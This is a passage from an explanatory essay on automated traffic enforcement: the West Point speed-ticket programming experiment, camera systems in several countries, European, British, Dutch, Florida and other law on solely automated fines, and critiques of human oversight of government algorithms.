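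A designer could fix that particular problem by having the software look for flashing lights behind the car. But the designer has to think of this beforehand, along with cases such as a police officer waving traffic through, a signal stuck on red or a driver escaping an attacker. An officer at the roadside only has to understand the situation in front of them. In an interview with Ars Technica, *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), Hartzog, a law professor, explained that with automated enforcement "you have to be able to predict different circumstances".

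Some offences are even harder to detect automatically because they include a mental element. Driving at 90 mph proves that a driver was speeding but not necessarily that the driver was reckless, since recklessness may depend on the traffic, the weather and what the driver knew. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that Hartzog and his co-author Gregory Conti, a computer scientist, doubted that authorities could automate laws that depend on culpability, because culpability is too difficult to determine automatically.

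Officers do not always use discretion well. They may let personal likes and dislikes decide whom they ticket, and Hartzog and colleagues accept that consistent automation can reduce that kind of bias. But a machine that treats everyone the same will also fine a driver who broke a rule to make way for an ambulance. One compromise is to issue the notice and let people explain afterwards, although this puts the burden of explaining on the innocent driver.

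### What happened when programmers automated speed limits

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested how much judgement automated enforcement still requires, even in an easy case like speeding. They asked 52 computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, to write software that would read a car's speed and issue mock tickets. The students worked separately for two weeks.

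Each programmer received the same driving data, taken from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during a commute of about an hour, and a file of speed limits that the researchers had constructed by hand. The programmers only had to decide when the car had broken the limit and how many tickets to issue. They did not have to identify a driver, read a plate or allow for a faulty radar.

The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". Accounts of the other instructions differ. Ars Technica quotes a passage from the paper in which a second group also received a written specification checked by a computer scientist and an attorney, and a third group received both the specification and a spoken briefing on it. Robohub does not mention the specification, and describes a choice between enforcing the letter of the law, by ticketing every violation, and enforcing its intent,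 by tolerating minor ones.

For the same journey, some programs issued no tickets, while another issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. All the programs used the same data and limits, so the difference came entirely from how the programmers interpreted the rule.

Rules that sound reasonable can lead to very different results. Suppose a driver exceeds the limit three times, for two minutes each time, by at most 4 mph, and the car records its speed once a second.

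| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for every reading above the limit | 360 |
| One for every continuous stretch above the limit | 3 |
| One per journey | 1 |
| None unless the driver exceeds the limit by more than 5 mph | 0 |

The first rule is absurd, but a statute that only forbids driving above the limit does not obviously rule it out. When an officer with a speed gun took one reading and wrote one ticket, nobody needed to decide where one offence ended and the next began. If a car reports its speed continuously, somebody has to decide this, and also whether speeding for a longer stretch is more serious.

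The data also showed that the Prius sometimes exceeded the limit on hills, even though the driver had set the cruise control to exactly the limit. The Oxford Uehiro Centre takes this as a reason to allow a margin above the limit, since drivers cannot control their speed perfectly. This seems a good reason, but it does not determine whether the margin should be 2 mph or 10 mph.

Afterwards the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own software. According to Robohub, all of them said no except one, who would agree if she could write a secret exemption for herself into the software.

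The experiment probably exaggerates how much ticket counts would differ between working systems. The programmers were students with no legal training, and a real authority would not let each programmer invent a policy and issue tickets under it. However, the researchers supplied clean data for one of the simplest offences, so the students had fewer ways to go wrong than the developers of a camera that detects drivers using phones.

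If an authority buys a system without specifying what counts as one offence, the supplier's programmers will have to decide. Robohub reports that the researchers wanted a body to set standards for automated enforcement and the code to be open to inspection. Harry Surden, who moderated the session, pointed out that the designers of tax software such as TurboTax had likewise made many judgements about tax law, which the US tax authority largely accepted without question.

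A legislature could avoid some of this by writing more precise laws, perhaps in something close to code. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a paper on law and computation that draws its examples from European traffic regulations, argues that this would probably not be enough, because laws containing numbers often have mathematical consequences that nobody wanted, and some of these could go unnoticed in code as well. Precise drafting should help programmers agree, but somebody still has to test whether the agreed rule gives sensible results on real journeys.

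### How far real systems have gone

By 2026, cameras in many countries could detect several offences at once, and some could see inside the vehicle. Information about what the cameras detect is much easier to find than information about whether a person checks the results, partly because manufacturers and authorities like to advertise detection.

| System | Steps that software performs | Does a person approve the result? |
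|---|---|---|
| Australian phone cameras | Photographs the driver and plate; flags a suspected phone | Yes, a reviewer confirms the offence before the owner gets a fine |
| Dubai's multi-offence units | Measure or recognise six types of offence | Published descriptions leave this unclear |
| Cape Town's pilot | Recognised phone use, missing seatbelts and illegal lane crossing | The city had not settled how it would use the evidence |
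| Chinese jaywalking cameras | Detect the crossing and search for the face; some display it publicly | Apparently not before display in at least one case; practice on fines varies |
| Iranian dress-code enforcement | Identifies people or vehicles and sends warnings | Varies; in one system a person reports the offence and software sends the warning |

The Australian phone cameras automate observation and a first attempt at applying the law. According to the ACLU, a human reviewer examines every photograph that the software flags, and the manufacturer says that reviewers see the driver but not the passengers. Acusensus has since installed its equipment in six Australian states and sold it to ten British police forces. In Western Australia, its newer trailer also detects speeding, missing seatbelts and unregistered vehicles. Traffic Technology Today reports that the trailer detected more than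 300,000 offences in an eight-month trial.

Reviewers in such a system have a better chance of catching errors than someone who checks speed readings, because they can see the alleged offence. For example, they can reject an image of a driver holding a biscuit rather than a phone. They still cannot see who was on the other end of a call, and some wrong fines have passed human review.

Dubai's authorities announced in 2025 that new roadside units would detect speeding, distracted driving, tailgating, sudden lane changes, illegal window tints and excessive noise. These offences require different amounts of interpretation. Speed and noise can be measured, although the unit must identify which of several cars made the noise. Tailgating can also be measured if the law specifies a distance or time gap. But a "sudden" lane change might be dangerous driving or a sensible way to avoid a child, and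 the unit would need to analyse the rest of the scene to distinguish the two.

The units use infrared imaging to see through tinted windows, and look for hand movements and the light patterns of a phone. KTC International, which supplies them, says they can also tell a seatbelt from clothing in poor light. These are the supplier's claims, and they concern only detection. Traffic Technology Today's description doesn't mention a human reviewer, but Dubai may still have one.

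Cape Town has been more cautious. Its pilot detected drivers who were using phones, not wearing seatbelts or crossing solid white lines. TechCabal's *Cape Town's AI traffic cameras showed promise. The law will decide* reports that the city then asked South Africa's chief prosecutor whether courts would accept the evidence, and said it had no plan for a mass rollout. Nerushka Bowan, a technology and privacy lawyer, told TechCabal that a human decision-maker must ultimately exercise judgement and that the accused must be able to challenge the evidence in court. The city has reason to want more automation because it recorded more than 2.7 million traffic offences in a year and does not have enough staff to deal with them.

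From about 2017, police in several Chinese cities, including Shenzhen, installed cameras that photograph pedestrians who cross on a red signal and search for their faces in a database. Some of these systems show the supposed offender on a large screen beside the road. In November 2018, a screen in Ningbo displayed Dong Mingzhu, a well-known businesswoman, as a jaywalker because a camera had photographed her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus.

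The face search correctly matched the picture to Dong, but the system wrongly found that she had crossed the road. The photograph clearly showed a bus, so presumably nobody checked it before it went on the screen. The Ningbo police admitted the mistake and deleted the record. The incident shows that the system publicly accused people without effective review, but it does not show that the system could also fine them without such review.

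Iran has applied similar tools to a rule about clothing. In April 2023, its police announced that they would use cameras to identify women who did not cover their hair in public and would warn them by text message. For women in cars, the police used the number plate to send the warning to the registered owner, and threatened to impound the vehicle for a repeat offence. This resembles owner liability for a speeding fine, except that the owner might be a father or husband who was not in the car.

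In March 2025, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran described an app called Nazer, which lets police and approved members of the public report a vehicle's plate, location and time. The app can then trigger a text message to the owner. A person observes the alleged offence and decides that it meets the definition, while software identifies the owner and sends the notice. Because that person is the accuser, somebody else needs to check the report. Otherwise, a malicious or mistaken user can cause a warning as easily as a faulty camera could.

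Cheaper detection produces more cases, so having a person approve each one costs more overall. Hartzog and colleagues ask whether an authority that automates surveillance will also have to automate the analysis to keep up. In Athens, eight cameras recorded roughly 40,000 violations within about a month of starting operation in December 2025, and the Greek government plans to have 2,500 cameras. At the same rate per camera, those would record about 12.5 million violations a month.

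The real total would probably be much lower, because drivers adapt and the pilot cameras may have been at especially bad junctions. But if a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each of 12.5 million cases, the work would take about 104,000 hours a month, or roughly 650 full-time staff. A national government could afford that, particularly if the fines paid for it. Giving reviewers less time per case, or having no reviewers, would be an obvious way to save money.

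## Whether a machine may issue the fine

People disagree about whether a machine that measures a car's speed may also issue the fine, with a person involved only if the driver contests it. Few object to the machine measuring the speed.

This section is about what an authority gains and loses if it keeps the camera but removes the human reviewer. Much of the public argument is about whether to have cameras, where to put them and how much to charge, and several popular arguments on both sides have little to do with removing the reviewer.

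### The case for a human decision

People who want a human to decide on fines often argue first for discretion: enforcing a law includes deciding when not to enforce it, and a machine that fines everyone who meets the definition of an offence does so without making that decision.

People who review camera images can have a lot to decide. Red-light cameras in Aventura, Florida, produced about 8,000 images a month. The city's contractor, American Traffic Solutions, discarded about 3,000 and sent the other 5,000 to the police. In its 2018 ruling on the programme, the Florida Supreme Court noted that officers approved only 65–70% of the images they reviewed. If they reviewed all 5,000, they rejected at least 1,500 cases a month that had already passed the contractor's check.

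Some of those cases probably needed judgement. Florida law forbids a red-light citation for a driver who turns right "in a careful and prudent manner" where right turns are allowed, and no sensor measures whether a turn was prudent. Supporters of automation can reply that the legislature could replace that phrase with a maximum speed for the turn, and that officials already use discretion when they write the rules. Aventura, for example, had to choose which line marked the edge of a junction, and picked the painted stop line over three alternatives. That kind of choice applies equally to every driver, whereas an officer's decision can vary with mood.

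This reply works for borderline measurements, but not for unforeseen excuses such as making way for an ambulance. A person has to consider those at some point, and the disagreement is about whether they must do so before the notice goes out.

Another argument is that a citation is an accusation, and a person should be answerable for it. In the Netherlands, computers fined the owners of uninsured vehicles in the name of an official identified only by the code 404040. The official attracted attention because he had apparently recorded tens of thousands of offences, including one at 23:55 on Christmas Eve. He had witnessed none of them, so he could not have answered a driver's questions about what he saw.

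An officer who approves a speed camera's photograph did not see the offence. The most useful witness is whoever tested the radar, and a court can question that person whether or not an officer approved the photograph. The reviewer therefore adds little as an accuser in speeding cases. The reviewer adds more when a photograph shows a driver who may be holding a phone, because the reviewer has judged what the picture shows and can defend that judgement.

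Nott objects in *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* that automated citations often leave the vehicle owner to notice an error, gather proof, contest the ticket and wait. In New York, cameras on two bus routes wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles for blocking bus lanes, including more than 870 that were legally parked. The transport authority blamed programming and mapping faults, cancelled the tickets and promised refunds.

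The New York case also slightly supports the opposing view. Because a mapping fault repeats the same error, the authority could cancel the whole batch of tickets once it found the fault, including tickets that nobody had contested. An officer's individual mistakes are harder to find. Nott also observes that errors like these occur despite claims that humans verify the results, so requiring a reviewer would not necessarily have prevented them.

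Many owners will pay a wrongful fine because the time needed to contest it is worth more to them than the fine. Suppose an innocent owner receives a $50 fine and would need three hours to contest it. Even if she is certain to win, contesting makes financial sense only if she values her time at less than about $17 an hour. A low rate of appeals therefore does not prove that an authority's fines are correct.

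Cheap detection also means drivers are fined more often. If officers catch one speeding trip in 500 and the fine is $100, speeding costs a driver an average of 20 cents per trip. A camera that catches every second trip raises this to $50, even though the legislature has not increased the fine. A commuter could also be fined several times before the first notice arrives.

Human review does little to solve this, because a government that wants more fines can hire more reviewers. Warning periods and lower fines address it directly. San Francisco began using speed cameras in March 2025 with a 60-day warning period, according to Local News Matters (2025). Fines there start at $50, for driving 11–15 mph over the limit. Drivers on low incomes pay half the fine, and those who receive public assistance pay a fifth.

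### The case for automation with an appeal

Supporters of automation value consistency, because a machine does not let off a driver who is charming or happens to know the officer.

Even if every camera is accurate and consistent, drivers across a city can be treated unequally, for instance if an authority puts more cameras in some neighbourhoods. The ACLU of Northern California said in a 2024 report that speed cameras had worsened racial disparities in ticketing in Chicago. Human review would not fix such disparities, because reviewers see only the drivers the cameras photographed. The better remedies are to choose camera sites by their crash records, as San Francisco says it has done, or to build speed bumps instead, as the ACLU suggests.

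Cameras may also reduce the number of roadside stops, which can turn into searches or fights. San Francisco's cameras read the rear number plate without identifying the driver. Fewer stops could be the greatest benefit of cameras for people whom officers stop unusually often. But this benefit comes from sending a letter instead of stopping the driver, so it would remain if someone checked the photograph first.

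Most of the gains in road safety also don't depend on removing the human reviewer. San Francisco had 42 traffic deaths and more than 500 collisions with severe injuries in 2024, and its mayor called speeding the leading cause. Since reliable tickets make people drive more slowly, cameras could well prevent some of these crashes. Removing the reviewer would prevent more only if review was limiting the number of cameras or delaying the notices.

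Human review may limit how many cases some systems can handle, but not every claim of overload is convincing. The sergeant in charge in Aventura testified that checking all the images would overwhelm the city. At one minute each, checking 8,000 images a month would take about 133 hours, less than one full-time job. Either each review took much longer than a minute, or the officers had little time to spare from other work. Review is a more serious problem for a national network with millions of cases a month.

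The relevant argument against requiring a human reviewer is that fines are small and reversible. Unlike a night in a cell, a $50 fine can be refunded with interest. If a mistake is easy to correct, it may be reasonable to wait until someone reports it.

How small and reversible a fine is depends on the person's finances and on the consequences of not paying. San Francisco charges $500 for driving faster than 100 mph, and some people could not easily pay that and wait for a refund. If an unpaid fine leads to surcharges, debt collection or the loss of a licence, a later refund does not undo the harm. Automation is much easier to defend if an objection suspends the fine and these consequences until a person has reviewed the case.

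### When a reviewer is worth having

Supporters and opponents of automated fines could agree on many cases if they agreed on how severe the penalty is, how much judgement the offence requires and how easy it is to appeal. A fixed $50 fine for a measured speed, with a free appeal that suspends payment, is a good candidate for automation. A licence suspension is not a good candidate because the penalty is severe, and neither is a fine for a "sudden" lane change, because someone has to judge what counts as sudden.

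Suppose an authority sends a million notices a year, a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, and review catches half of the errors. Review then takes about 8,300 hours a year whatever the error rate, but the number of errors it catches rises in proportion to that rate.

| Share of notices that are wrong | Wrongful fines that review prevents | Hours of review per wrongful fine prevented |
|---|---|---|
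| 0.5% | 2,500 | 3.3 |
| 0.05% | 250 | 33 |

If an innocent driver needs three hours to contest a fine, review at the higher error rate takes about as much of the authority's time as it saves drivers. Review then seems worthwhile, because the driver did nothing wrong and might have paid without contesting. At the lower error rate, the same staff might prevent more wrongful fines by testing cameras or answering appeals quickly. If the penalty were a suspended licence, though, 33 hours of work to prevent one wrongful suspension could be justified.

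These low error rates do not refute the view that the state should never accuse a person unless an official has decided to, because that view is about what people are owed. But its supporters need to explain why a quick click by an official would be enough.

### European law allows automated fines if legislators authorise them

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Only the last is much use to an authority that issues fines, since few drivers would consent. The authorising law must also include suitable safeguards.

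The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, governs how the police and other bodies use personal data to detect, prosecute or punish criminal offences. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A law may authorise exceptions if it gives people at least the right to human intervention by the authority. Countries classify traffic offences differently, so an automated speeding fine could fall under either the GDPR or the directive.

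The word "adverse" leaves room for some useful automation. An authority could let software discard blurred images or photographs of cars that crossed on green, because software that can only close cases does not fine anybody. It might let some guilty drivers off, but it poses little risk to innocent ones.

Both laws are stricter about biometric data, such as face templates. Under the directive, the police may process such data only where strictly necessary, and a fully automated decision based on it needs additional safeguards. A number plate is personal data but not biometric data. A system that identified jaywalkers by their faces in order to fine them would therefore need a stronger legal justification than one that identified speeding cars by their plates.

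An authority might try to avoid these rules by employing someone to approve whatever the machine proposes. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA said that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

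The judges worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The lender would have to explain the score but generally could not, while SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, would have no duty to explain it. A driver could face the same problem if a camera company kept its software secret and the police simply approved its results.

The ruling may not apply to every system with a human reviewer. It concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the court did not say how often a human must reject a machine's answer. Aventura's officers, who rejected about a third of the images they saw, would probably satisfy a European court. Reviewers who approve 99% of a speed camera's photographs are harder to judge, because they may not be looking at the photographs or the camera may be right that often.

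The court also described Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it, so an authority cannot justify unlawful automated fines because nobody complained. The prohibition does not stop a machine from detecting offences, and a legislature can still authorise automated penalties if it includes safeguards. The court said that these must include measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination, and the rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision.

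### Britain has relaxed its rule

Britain used to have a similar rule. The original version of *Law enforcement processing* (2018), the part of its data protection law that covers policing, barred the police from taking a significant decision by automated means alone unless the law required or authorised it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced this rule, and a parallel one for other organisations, from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

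An organisation may now take most significant decisions by machine alone if it tells people about the decision, lets them make representations, provides human intervention on request and lets them contest the result. Under data protection law, the police could therefore automate a speeding fine based on a number plate without specific authorisation. Other laws may still require an officer or a court to act at some stage.

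The Act keeps a stricter rule for face matches because they use biometric data to identify someone, which it treats as sensitive. The police may not let a machine alone make a significant decision based even partly on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises the decision. Someone the software wrongly identifies is unlikely to have consented, so in practice Parliament would have to authorise fully automated fines based on face matches.

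The revised *Data Protection Act 2018* also lets the police omit the four safeguards where this is necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This exemption could make sense if telling a suspect about a decision would tip them off, but it is hard to see how it would apply to an ordinary fine, because the authority has to notify the owner to collect it.

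Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, but the Act does not define that phrase. It only requires anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using software to evaluate or predict things about a person). With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations defining what counts as meaningful. They could exclude reviewers who approve cases without looking, or accept a very brief check. On 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, began consulting on guidance.

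The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would probably not count as entirely automated if a reviewer could have intervened but never did. If ministers defined "meaningful" in that way for the police, a reviewer who never opened the file might meet the definition.

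### Dutch courts and the official who never slept

The Netherlands has gone further than most countries in letting computers issue penalties. A 1999 amendment to its traffic penalty law allowed officials to impose fines for offences established "by automated means". The vehicle authority then compared its registers by computer to find vehicles whose insurance or roadworthiness certificate had lapsed. Because the law still required an official to impose each fine, a large number were attributed to a single official, identified as 404040.

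In February 2014, the appeal court of Arnhem-Leeuwarden cancelled a man's fine because nobody could tell which officer had made the decision. In June, after receiving fuller information, the same court upheld another of his fines. It found that an official did not have to consider each case individually unless there were special circumstances. Before issuing a fine for lack of insurance, the system wrote to the vehicle's owner, who could reply with proof of cover. If the owner replied, the authority dealt with the case individually. If not, the computer issued the fine, and the court attributed it to the official responsible for the system.

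The system for roadworthiness certificates sent no such letter. In July 2015, the appeal court cancelled a €130 fine because nobody had been able to consider special circumstances before the computer issued it. The Supreme Court quashed that ruling on 16 February 2016, as the government confirmed in a written answer to the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2016). The Supreme Court held that an official has the power to fine even when unable to consider special circumstances first. The owner can raise them on appeal.

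The appeal court's approach still seems like better policy. An extra letter costs little, and it gives an owner whose record is wrong the chance to correct it before owing anything. The authority can still automate the cases in which nobody replies. The main disadvantages are that it causes delay and that some people do not open their post.

The scope of the Supreme Court's ruling is also unclear. A register check involves no camera and hardly any interpretation, because it only establishes whether a certificate was valid on a certain date. The government also mentioned average-speed cameras when it explained the 1999 amendment to Parliament, which suggests that it wanted to allow automated fines for speeding too. But the Supreme Court did not have to decide who would count as the responsible official for a speed camera.

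The ruling also came before the GDPR took effect in 2018. In *De betekenis van de AVG voor geautomatiseerde besluitvorming door de overheid*, Jak and Bastiaans (2018) concluded that Article 22 applies to Dutch administrative decisions made solely by computers, although national law can provide an exception. *Gegevensbescherming de bestuursrechtelijke aspecten van de AVG* (2023), a Dutch article on data protection and administrative law, reports researchers' finding that a right to lodge an objection does not by itself satisfy Article 22. They also found that Dutch administrative law does not regulate the decision to automate. This is a serious omission because that decision can affect far more people than any single fine.

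Dutch practice relies heavily on appeals, so it matters how easy they are. *Achtergrondinformatie wet Mulder*, an undated guide from the Dutch legal aid board (Raad voor Rechtsbijstand), describes two main stages. The owner has six weeks to appeal to the public prosecutor and does not have to pay in the meantime. To take the case to a judge, the owner must deposit the full amount of the fine, and gets it back only after winning. The guide still uses an old name for the appeal court, so the rules may have changed. The deposit weakens the argument for automation, because it is hardest on the people whom a wrongful fine harms most.

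The government told the Tweede Kamer (2024) that the authorities had imposed about 8.4 million traffic fines in the previous year, and that 84% of people paid on time. If one fine in 1,000 were wrong, there would be about 8,400 wrongful fines, and people would probably have paid many of them on time.

### Florida requires an officer to decide

Florida's courts have considered a different arrangement, in which a private company sorts the images and the police issue the citation. In *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), a state appeal court upheld the dismissal of a red-light ticket. It found that the city had unlawfully delegated police power by letting its contractor decide which images an officer would see. According to FlaglerLive, a local news site, the company issued the citations from its office in Arizona with an officer's electronic signature.

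Luis Torres Jimenez challenged Aventura's programme on similar grounds. He did not deny turning right on red where a sign forbade it. In *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez*, the appeal court rejected his claim that the contractor had "unfettered discretion" over the images, partly because the city had given the contractor written guidelines and told it to send doubtful images to the police.

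The Florida Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2018 and disapproved *Arem* where the two conflicted. A contractor may review images for any purpose except deciding whether there is probable cause for a citation, which only a trained officer may do. When an officer in Aventura clicked "accept", the system added the officer's electronic signature and badge number to the citation, so the driver knew who had made the decision.

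Jimenez also complained that other drivers might have escaped a ticket because the contractor discarded their images. The court compared this to an officer who stops one speeding driver and misses another. The comparison is reasonable, and it supports giving an authority more freedom to automate decisions to drop cases than decisions to bring them. By the same reasoning, software could probably sort images in place of the contractor, but it could not replace the officer.

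The ruling sets no minimum time for an officer to look at each image. The finding that officers in Aventura rejected about a third of the images gave the courts good evidence that their review was genuine. If a city's officers approved every image in a few seconds, an officer would still formally decide each case, but a driver would have a better argument that nobody had really made a decision.

### American speed-camera laws limit other things

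American lawmakers have also tried to restrict where cameras operate, what they must photograph and how drivers can contest the result. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 652* (2024), as amended by the House, contained several such limits:

- Local authorities could not use automated speed cameras on interstate roads or state highways.
- Where local authorities could still use speed cameras, they could not collect a penalty unless the camera had photographed the driver.
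- Only a trained officer could operate a handheld or staffed camera for citations sent by post.
- Drivers could ask for a hearing before an independent officer and then go to court.

The bill's defences cover several circumstances that a camera may miss. A driver could avoid a penalty by showing that the car was stolen, that an officer had ordered the manoeuvre, that an emergency vehicle needed to pass, or that ice or heavy rain had made it more dangerous to comply. The driver would still have to prove the defence after the citation arrived.

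The bill did not itself require a person to approve each citation from an unattended camera. The photograph of the driver would help an owner show that somebody else was driving, but it would not help the owner challenge an incorrect speed reading. It would also record more about the people in the car, which would intrude on their privacy.

A 2023 California law allows speed cameras in six cities for a five-year pilot and sets the fines. The time limit gives legislators a reason to examine the error rate before they make the system permanent, though this only helps if the cities record their mistakes.

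### Germany, France and China

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue an administrative decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment. Traffic fines follow a separate law on regulatory offences, which gives the authority discretion over whether to pursue a case, so even a speeding fine is difficult to describe as purely mechanical. An authority could write its discretion into a fixed rule, such as ignoring anything less than 5 km/h over the limit, but it would then have decided in advance to disregard any circumstances the rule leaves out.

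Article 10 of France's 2023 law for the Paris Olympics allowed a trial of software that analysed video of public places for certain events, such as abandoned objects or dangerous crowd movements, but banned facial recognition in the trial. An alert could not by itself justify any decision about an individual or any step in a prosecution. This rule suits such software well, because people in a crowd that starts running may need help rather than a fine. The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. In April 2025, the Constitutional Council struck down an extension because Parliament had attached it to an unrelated transport law. The government then proposed another extension in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

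China's Administrative Penalty Law concentrates on the quality of the evidence. Article 41, added in 2021, requires legal and technical checks of monitoring equipment before authorities use it, and they must publish its locations. They must also review each record and may use it as evidence for a penalty only if it passes this review. People must be able to look up the alleged offence and respond to it. The article does not specify that a person must carry out the review, so it is less clear than Florida's requirement for an officer. However, the equipment checks can catch faults that reviewers usually miss.

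Of these measures, only the Louisiana bill would have stopped local authorities from using machines to detect offences, and only on certain roads. The others differ mainly in whether a person must act before a penalty is issued or only if someone objects.

| Law or ruling | Can a machine issue the penalty alone? | When must a person be involved? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Only if a law authorises it, apart from consent and contracts | On request |
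| EU: Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Only if a law authorises it | On request |
| UK police, using a number plate | Yes, as far as data protection law is concerned | On request, or in a later reconsideration |
| UK police, using a face match | Only with explicit consent or if a law requires or authorises it | On request, or in a later reconsideration |
| Netherlands, register checks | Yes, if an official is responsible for the system | On appeal |
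| Florida, red-light cameras | No | Before the citation |
| Louisiana bill, unstaffed cameras | The bill did not forbid it | At a hearing, if the driver asks |
| Germany, section 35a | Only if a law allows it and there is no discretion | Before the decision, if it involves discretion |
| France, Olympics trial | No, an alert could not be the sole basis | Before any decision about a person |
| China, Article 41 | Not on the basis of unreviewed records | The authority must review records first, but the article does not specify a person |

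## The view that human review does not protect people

Nearly all the rules described so far rely on human review at some point, whether before an arrest or after a driver complains. Some critics think these rules give false comfort because they doubt that reviewers can reliably catch the machine's mistakes. These critics do not want the machine to decide alone either.

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people cannot do what such policies ask of them, that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable, and that the operator gets the blame when such a system fails. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight, by which he means a person's judgement about each individual result. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion,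 and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

### What the rules ask of reviewers

Limits on solely automated decisions are the easiest to evade, because an authority can comply by having someone approve each decision without reviewing it. Giving staff real discretion avoids that problem, but they may use it badly. Green cites experiments in which people rejected accurate advice from algorithms and followed inaccurate advice. He also cites studies of American judges who saw software's risk scores for defendants. The judges often overruled recommendations to release people and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

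Officers in Aventura rejected about a third of the red-light images they saw. This suggests that they looked at the images, but they might still have rejected the wrong ones.

Under policies that require "meaningful" review, the reviewer is usually expected to have the authority to disagree with the software, to understand it and to weigh all the other evidence. Green replies that judges already have the authority to disagree. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the result.

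He traces the difficulty to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the staff, then asks them to spot its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* makes a similar point about facial recognition. The software often matches faces better than people do and tends to fail on the hardest images, so a person may be unable to correct it.

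Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check at the time. A face match is already right or wrong, and a detective can often find out which by checking an alibi. The evidence about judges therefore applies only partly to detectives. It probably applies better to an operator who sees only two photographs. Green also mentions a contrary evaluation, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors.

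### Review as a reason to keep a flawed system

Green also argues that institutions cite human review to justify using software despite their concerns about it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it can never change a sentence. If it can, the court's concerns about errors and bias remain, and he doubts that a judge's discretion can remove them.

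Face searches largely avoid this contradiction, because a match can give detectives a lead without settling anything. Green advises more generally that an authority whose staff must often overrule an algorithm should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This makes sense for a system that gives a single answer, but when a search is designed to return 20 candidates, nearly all of them will be wrong, so frequent rejections don't indicate a fault.

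The Home Office's defence of the Police National Database is close to what Green would predict, because the Home Office cited trained reviewers as protection against a known bias while the police kept the lower threshold. But having reviewers evidently does not always stop an authority from dealing with a fault. The Home Office also bought better software, and Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that Essex Police suspended live facial recognition in March 2026 because of accuracy and bias risks.

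Defenders of review can reply that catching some errors is better than catching none, which is true if the authority would use the software in the same way without reviewers. Suppose reviewers catch a share *c* of false matches, but their presence encourages the authority to generate *k* times as many. Then *k*(1 − *c*) false matches get through for every one that would have got through without review. If reviewers catch 60%, more false matches get through with review than without it once *k* exceeds 2.5.

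The British threshold change gives a rough idea of what *k* might be, since four times as many searches produced a potential match at the lower threshold. If false matches rose in the same proportion, reviewers would have to catch three-quarters of them to bring the number down to what the higher threshold would produce without review.

### How the operator gets the blame

When a reviewed system fails, the reviewer is an obvious person to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared this to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control, and the technology still appears sound.

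One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped to cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in a crucial tank, so operators relied on another reading, which was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

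Elish finds a similar pattern after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the woman, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the car's own safety features. Press coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down.

This differs from ordinary scapegoating because nobody has to plan it. The system gives the operator formal responsibility without enough information or power to exercise it. Elish limits her claim to how the press and public assign blame, not legal liability. In her counterexample, newspapers blamed the computer when a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients overdoses. The technician could not have seen the fault, and months of inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. This suggests that a thorough investigation before anyone assigns blame may help protect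 operators.

Green applies the idea to a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match. The police chief and the three companies behind the face search system blamed the human investigation. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they brought software known to be less accurate on Black faces to the US city with the largest share of Black residents.

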